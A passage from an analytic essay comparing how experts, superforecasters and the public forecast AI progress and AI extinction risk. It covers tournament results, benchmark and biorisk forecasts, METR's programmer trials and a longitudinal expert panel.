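Rosenberg and his colleagues did a similar calculation for pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, they expected the METR question to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that narrowing would probably have to come from the concerned participants, who said they would worry less if years of progress went by without such a finding. Other popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, mattered even less. One of the more informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

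These figures cover one crux at a time, so several surprises together might change people's views much more. They also depend on people knowing how they would react to news, and Karger says he hasn't seen good data on whether anyone can predict that.

### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to something very bad happening because of AI in the next thousand years. This category was much broader than existential catastrophe, since it included a halving of the population or a large fall in human wellbeing as well as extinction.

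The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

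The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. More knowledge of machine learning wouldn't settle which starting point is better, and philosophers, historians and thoughtful citizens could reasonably join that argument.

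People who gave low probabilities could still take the risk seriously. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the organisers of the original tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

### Were the experts worried to begin with?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the institute recruited worried experts, since people willing to spend four months debating human extinction probably think it's a serious possibility. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger admits that the recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and that the experts don't represent any larger group.

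But selection could also have pushed the numbers the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so superforecasters as a whole may be even less worried than those in the tournament.

Recruitment probably can't fully explain the experts' higher estimates, since even the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%. That figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but it's far closer to the tournament experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

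The AI specialists may also have anchored on other people's numbers. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The superforecasters had the same list but gave much lower estimates, perhaps because they are better at resisting an anchor or because they had a low opinion of the sources.

### Do superforecasters beat specialists?

Another explanation is that the superforecasters' skills didn't suit the question. They tend to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and gold prices. But AI far more capable than people would have no precedent, and someone who looks only at past technologies would fail to foresee it.

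The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on questions resolved by mid-2025. However, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters did so by more.

Still, ignorance of AI's potential probably explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AI would match people or transform the economy by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. That is a third of the AI specialists' estimate without that assumption.

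People who trust the lower numbers often rely on a general claim that superforecasters predict better than specialists. The best-known evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. Superforecasters were supposedly about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If that comparison were fair, it would weaken the competence objection, because the analysts had knowledge that the public couldn't get.

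The comparison wasn't very fair, though. The figure became public only through a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and much of the data is still classified. The analysts made their forecasts on an internal prediction market, where people trade on what they expect to happen. Such markets work poorly with few traders. The superforecasters' side pooled individual forecasts using statistical methods, which seem to do notably better. The superforecasters' advantage may therefore come partly from how their forecasts were combined.

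The analysts also may not have been experts on what they were forecasting. A specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa, for example, could have been guessing the price of the rouble. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this happened. The episode shows that amateurs can be very good at forecasting world events, but not that they beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects. Karger more carefully says that ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts', or perhaps more so, in some domains.

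The superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Most of the AI specialists have no forecasting record at all, but success on such short-term questions is only weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2100.

The tournament produced one more piece of evidence for low estimates. Participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In other studies, people with this skill have also tended to be more accurate on short-run questions. But the skill is mainly one of understanding people, so someone very good at it could still be wrong about AI.

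### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Neither 3% nor 0.38% may mean much, because hardly anyone is good at estimating the probability of unlikely events. Most forecasting research uses questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told *New York Times* journalists that she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause extinction, but put the chance at about 15%.

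The institute tested this on several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to the same people, showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, and asked them to answer in odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The researchers had given them no new information about AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

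The new answers weren't obviously better than the old ones. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes alone, which is 1 in 25,000. If that's roughly right, 1 in 15 million for all causes is hundreds of times too low. When the researchers repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on offer. They may have meant "very unlikely" and picked whatever number seemed to express it.

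The public's estimate of 5% was almost the same as the experts' 6%, but it collapsed when the format changed, which shows that agreeing with experts isn't a sign of knowledge. It is also good evidence against relying on unbriefed members of the public for probabilities of extinction, and the competence objection is right on that narrow point. A pollster could find that the public sees a serious danger or practically none, depending on how they ask.

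It is much weaker evidence about informed laypeople, because a list of rare events can help people estimate small probabilities but doesn't teach them about AI. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger said that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He put the real figure at around 1 in 50,000. Unlike sting deaths, extinction has no records against which to check an estimate.

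The question format might affect experts' answers just as much, but as of September 2024 Karger and his colleagues hadn't tested this on experts or superforecasters. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. That sounds reasonable, but until somebody runs the experiment, which would be cheap, we won't know how much of the AI specialists' 3% comes from having been asked for a percentage.

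## How short-run forecasts about AI turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. These shorter-run questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September.

### Four AI results that surprised both groups

Three of the AI questions were about how high the best model would score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school level and above, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the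 probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures appear to be the probabilities each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions, because results would fall above their median forecast as often as below it. Both groups therefore underestimated AI's progress. But the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the experts' forecasts were clearly better.

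The four results are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because language models got better at many things at once, and anyone who underestimated that general improvement was likely to be wrong on all four questions. A single event, such as the Olympiad gold medal, also settles little. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance and the other group 2.3%, so it favours the experts by a factor of almost four. But both groups had called it unlikely, and even for a calibrated forecaster, events at 8.6% happen about one time in 12 and events at 2.3% about one time in 43.

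### The scores on all 38 questions

Experts answering questions in their own field were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores spread), which could easily be due to chance.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but only matched them overall, and the climate questions help explain why. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where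 progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

The AI specialists may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have been more enthusiastic about their own subject, as climate specialists seem to be about theirs. Four related questions aren't enough to tell which.

The institute also gave the questions to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the difference between the middle of the field and the 3rd percentile. That gap is ten times the largest gap between groups of participants. The scores combine all the topics, so they don't show how the public did on AI alone.

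This is good evidence that unbriefed people forecast badly, but a lack of specialist training can't be the main reason, since most superforecasters lacked it too. The superforecasters had a talent for forecasting and had spent four months reading, arguing in teams and competing for prizes. An ordinary citizen can't acquire that talent but could do some of the reading. We can't tell from the scores how much the talent and the preparation each contributed, so the scores barely change how likely premise 3 is (that laypeople can't close the gap with experts).

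Individual participants, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and on those questions a carefully considered forecast of 2% scores about the same as an automatic 0%.

However, "nothing changes" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH or the Olympiad. The rule's good overall score is a reason to be modest about forecasting in general, but it doesn't suggest that someone could have foreseen AI progress by assuming nothing would change.

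A layperson would have done better to copy the median forecast, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend line. On the AI questions, the experts' median was the better one to copy, but a layperson couldn't have known that from the two groups' overall scores.

### Why accuracy didn't predict beliefs about extinction

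The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. If the most accurate participants had tended to give high estimates of extinction risk, or low ones, that would have been some reason to side with them. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

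The people who disagreed about extinction may not have disagreed much about the next few years. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Two forecasters might both expect AI to win Olympiad gold around 2030 but disagree about whether people will keep control of much more capable systems later. AI won gold earlier than that, so both were equally wrong about the date, and the result provides no evidence about which of them is right about control.

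Luck could also hide a real relationship. A score based on a few dozen questions, many of them about things that were never likely to happen, is a rough measure of skill. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores and luck accounts for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about extinction would then shrink in the data to:

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

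With 100 forecasters, chance often produces correlations of 0.1 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The near-zero results rule out a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk, but skill could still be modestly linked to those beliefs.

Accuracy on the 38 questions may also have little to do with how well someone judges extinction risk. A person could score well by knowing that green hydrogen projects tend to run late. Sarma and colleagues describe extending track records from short-range questions to long-range ones with different characteristics as an open problem.

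Leaving the correlation aside, the AI specialists were more worried and also made more accurate forecasts of AI progress, which is some evidence that they are right to be worried. Some superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk partly because they thought very capable AI was a long way off, and they should now be less confident in those estimates. But the superforecasters' estimates had stayed fairly low even assuming very capable AI by 2070, so misjudging its pace explains only part of the disagreement.

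More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will be a better test of who understands the pace of AI, but it still won't test who understands the danger.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

The participants had been warned about underestimating AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, which his group had helped create. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters, generalists on a site called Hypermind, predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by the end of June 2025. A Google model called Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, so almost four years of expected progress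 took one year. Steinhardt (2022) told other researchers in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress had been much faster than predicted.

Expertise didn't help at first. Steinhardt, the specialist, had thought the generalist forecasters' numbers were too high, so he would have done worse than they did. He had the impression that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Extending the trend would also have failed, since scores were around 7%, with no sign of a jump to 50%.

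In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU score at the 66th, where the 50th is his middle guess. The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH the second time but again set their MMLU range far too low.

Sarma and colleagues summarise these results by saying that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. That is broadly right, but the evidence is thin. Steinhardt was one researcher with two forecasts. The tournament's specialists looked better than its superforecasters at that point, but the questions were about 2024, so nobody could score their forecasts yet.

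Steinhardt suspected that the experts had improved partly because they were now writing down numbers for a small reward. He had based his low opinion of their earlier forecasts on hallway conversations. If he was right, a layperson should give more weight to a probability that an expert has thought about and recorded than to the same expert's offhand remark in an interview.

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't noticed that Minerva had just reached 50%. Once they knew, they raised their forecasts a good deal, but even the revised forecasts were too low. As with the early estimates of how deadly COVID-19 was, part of the specialists' advantage was knowing a single published fact, which anyone who knew to look for it could have learned in a minute.

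### AI and epidemics

Experts can also be wrong about when a dangerous ability will arrive, even if they're right about how dangerous it would be. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

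The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025.

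The 0.3% probably already reflected the late date. An overall risk is the average of the risk if AI has the abilities and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case. If the risk with the abilities is 1.5%, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance of AI having them in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. These are group medians, so individual experts may have reasoned differently. Still, someone who accepted the experts' 1.5% and then learned about o3 should have estimated an overall risk well above 0.3%, assuming the other abilities weren't far behind.

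A layperson could make that update without knowing any virology. The experts did the hard part by estimating how much a given ability would add to the danger, and a news report supplied the rest. A practical way for laypeople to use expert judgement on AI risk is to ask experts for forecasts of the form "if AI can do X, the risk is Y", then keep track of what AI can do.

The method depends on the condition being a good sign of danger, and a written test of troubleshooting may not be. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts of a more realistic test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only internet access, while the other also had the language models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards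 removed. Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

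AI made no detectable difference, though nearly everyone had expected it to help. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, and the biosecurity experts fell in the middle. This ranking is tentative because the samples were small and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

The virologists' laboratory experience may have led them to misjudge beginners more than AI, since people who have done something for years often forget how hard it was to learn. Their median forecasts imply that AI would add 10 percentage points to the success rate, close to the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. The virologists differed mainly in expecting 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet.

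The results changed people's opinions, but not by much. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together, whereas months of argument in the extinction tournament had barely narrowed the disagreement. Here too the forecasters saw one another's estimates, but they also saw the results of an experiment, which may well have influenced them more.

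They left open the possibility that AI would help later. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it.

### Sixteen programmers

Machine-learning researchers write code for a living, so they ought to be good judges of how much AI helps with it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran an experiment to measure how much AI helps experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

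The programmers, 34 economists, and 54 machine-learning experts from universities and leading AI companies predicted the trial's result. The economists and machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The last column applies each figure to a job that would take an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour job takes |
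|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

All three groups predicted that AI would speed up the work, but it slowed the work down. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the forecasts. The machine-learning experts did no better than the economists, and both did worse than the people who would be doing the work. The study included no laypeople, so we can't say whether they would have done better, though anyone who assumed AI would make no difference would have beaten all three groups.

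The experts had reasons for their forecasts, as earlier trials on artificial programming tasks had found that AI cut completion time by 21% to 56%. Those tasks were self-contained, whereas these programmers were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers knew the projects extremely well, which gave them information the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work.

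It's odder that the programmers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up. They were fairly good at judging time in general, since their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They may have misjudged AI's effect because programmers find out every day how long a job took, but never how long the same job would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's conditions for learning from experience are met for estimating how long a job will take, but not for estimating how much time AI saves.

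The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that programmers who had been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both intervals include no effect. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back jobs for the same reason. The trial was therefore losing the people and jobs that would show the largest gains, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured.

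Programmers were wrong about AI's average effect on their speed, but they do seem to have had some idea which jobs it would help with more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Measuring the benefit has since become harder. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had multiplied the value and speed of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value, and the median for speed was 3 times. The respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right,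 but METR warns that such survey answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the trial's results, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR's researchers don't agree among themselves either. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 ordinary firms, found that AI made coding more productive but that output didn't rise as much, because people had to spend longer reviewing the code.

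The experts of early 2025 may therefore have been wrong mainly about timing. That only partly excuses them, because they were asked about a specific trial and had been told which tools and projects it involved.

### Test scores and practical effects

Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they overestimated how much it would help people in the programming and laboratory trials. One reason could be that a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a clear score, which companies can work to improve, while the practical benefit also depends on the person using the AI, how well they can check its answers, and whatever else slows the job down. For example, a forecaster who hears that a model outscores virologists may forget that virology also involves laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

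The pattern isn't reliable enough to use as a rule. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close. On practical matters they were wrong in both directions:

- They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion. It was $30.4 billion.
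- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high". It did.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did.

AI revenue could grow even though AI slowed down the programmers in the programming trial, because they believed it was helping, and people buy what they believe helps. AI may also have been saving other customers a great deal of time. Either way, revenue measures how much people use AI and what they will pay for it, which can rise much faster than the measured benefit.

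OpenAI's rating is also a judgement about what a model might enable, so it can be "high" even though novices in Active Site's laboratory gained nothing from using AI. Active Site tested beginners with models from a few months earlier, while OpenAI's threshold concerned help for someone with basic training in a relevant field.

The kind of question matters more to the competence objection than the direction of the error. AI specialists predicted how quickly models would improve on tests better than superforecasters did, though their forecasts were still not good. Machine-learning experts did no better than economists at predicting what AI would do for programmers, and virologists probably did worse than superforecasters at predicting what it would do for novices in a laboratory. Estimating AI risk requires judging both test performance and practical effects. A layperson who has read that AI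 passed a virology exam has equally good reason to ask a virologist how much the exam matters and to ask whether anybody has tried the AI in a laboratory.

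## The same questions about AI put to experts, superforecasters and the public

Few studies have put the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has done so in regular surveys since June 2025. It plans to run the project, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for at least three years.

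Participants get background on each question, including recent figures where they exist and the rule for deciding the answer, so the public on this panel are better informed than most public samples. A page of background is much less than a weekend's reading, but the panel comes closer than most surveys to testing premise 3 of the competence objection, that laypeople can't close the gap with experts.

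### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers wanted people a government would be likely to consult, so they approached highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Of the industry group, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

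Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists took part. About 28% of those who did had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving participants with these ties less weight did not meaningfully change the results, but weighting cannot correct for traits that were not measured.

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of these 1,400 had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The organisers weighted the public's answers to match the population on age, income, education, party and other traits, but weighting cannot make people who enjoy long forecasting surveys representative of the public.

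Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median time spent on each survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. Part of any gap between experts and the public could therefore come from differences in effort rather than knowledge.

Accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The organisers use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, such as a share of working hours, participants usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for each. At the 25% mark, every point by which a number is too high costs 0.75, and every point by which it is too low costs 0.25. Someone thinking of raising the number slightly should stop when the expected cost equals the expected saving:

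0.75 × chance the result is below = 0.25 × chance the result is above

The two sides are equal when the chance of falling below is 25%, which is what the question asked for.

### Experts expect more than the public

The table gives median forecasts. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days.

| | Figure shown to participants | Experts | Public |
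|---|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | none | 25% | 15% |

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected significantly less progress on 71% of them and more on 21%.

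Those percentages show how often the groups differed, but not by how much. A randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, so it would be hard to guess from a single forecast which group a person belonged to.

On at least one question, the public gave a higher number than experts did. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, while experts expected 1.6%. All participants had read that a drug takes about ten years to get from its first trials to approval. But one expert added that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the last phase of trials, which few laypeople would know. As with early estimates of how deadly COVID-19 was, one more sentence of briefing might have removed much of this gap.

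Nobody knows yet which group is right about 2030. The experts in the 2022 tournament also expected faster AI progress than the other group did, and they were more accurate on benchmarks. That is a reason to side with the experts on FrontierMath, but a weaker one on working hours, since experts have overestimated how much AI would help people at work. The organisers intend to score each group as the questions resolve.

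### Superforecasters, kinds of expert and company leaders

The superforecasters' answers were mostly close to the experts'. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26%. With only 60 superforecasters, the comparison could easily miss a modest difference. If one expert and one superforecaster were picked at random, the expert would expect more progress about 55% of the time, so superforecasters fall between the experts and the public overall.

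The superforecasters' predictions didn't always fall between those of the experts and the public. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, even lower than the public's 12%. But the superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of new drug sales in 2040, far more than the experts' 25%.

Murphy and colleagues found little evidence for the popular view that economists doubt AI while people in the industry are excited about it. They compared each pair of expert groups on each of the 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed, but a large and consistent one would probably have shown up.

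The experts disagreed with one another, but not along professional lines. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of new drug sales in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. One wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the panel's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". So a layperson who wants to defer to the experts can't narrow the range of forecasts much by choosing economists over computer scientists.

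The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

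The panel gave its own dates in spring 2026, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant an affordable system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050:

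0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Some of the distance from Altman comes from this demanding definition, but probably not twenty years of it.

The two sides also disagreed about jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median panel expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

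Company leaders have seen unreleased models and also profit when people believe in fast progress, so their optimism could reflect either. Their record is mixed. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Tests from spring 2026 cast doubt on that, because the best model could reliably finish only software tasks that would take an expert about three hours or less. But on one question about mathematics, the people who believed the companies made more accurate forecasts.

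### Solving a Millennium Prize Problem

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered a survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by the time of the survey, so six remained.

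The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

AI did it in about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for how fluids flow can sometimes break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof had been checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That proof has also been formally verified.

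The panel's question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI substantially assisted them. Five specialists decide whether the assistance was substantial by voting on whether AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't been in a hurry. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's news, said that the problem "has apparently been settled". Its statement on the Riemann hypothesis, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), calls the announcement of a verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but adds that mathematicians still have to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof and that an unhurried evaluation remains valuable.

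Several panellists had already pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet. The panel's rule requires a report that a solution exists, not a prize, so these panellists may have read it too strictly. But if the organisers read it the same way, the 2027 question could resolve to "no" even though AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

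The specialists may also have to vote on the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The specialists would have to judge whether he would have found the proof without that suggestion. Navier-Stokes looks like the simpler case, since AI agents produced that proof.

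The table gives the Brier score for the median expert's forecast, where lower is better, under both outcomes.

| Deadline | Forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

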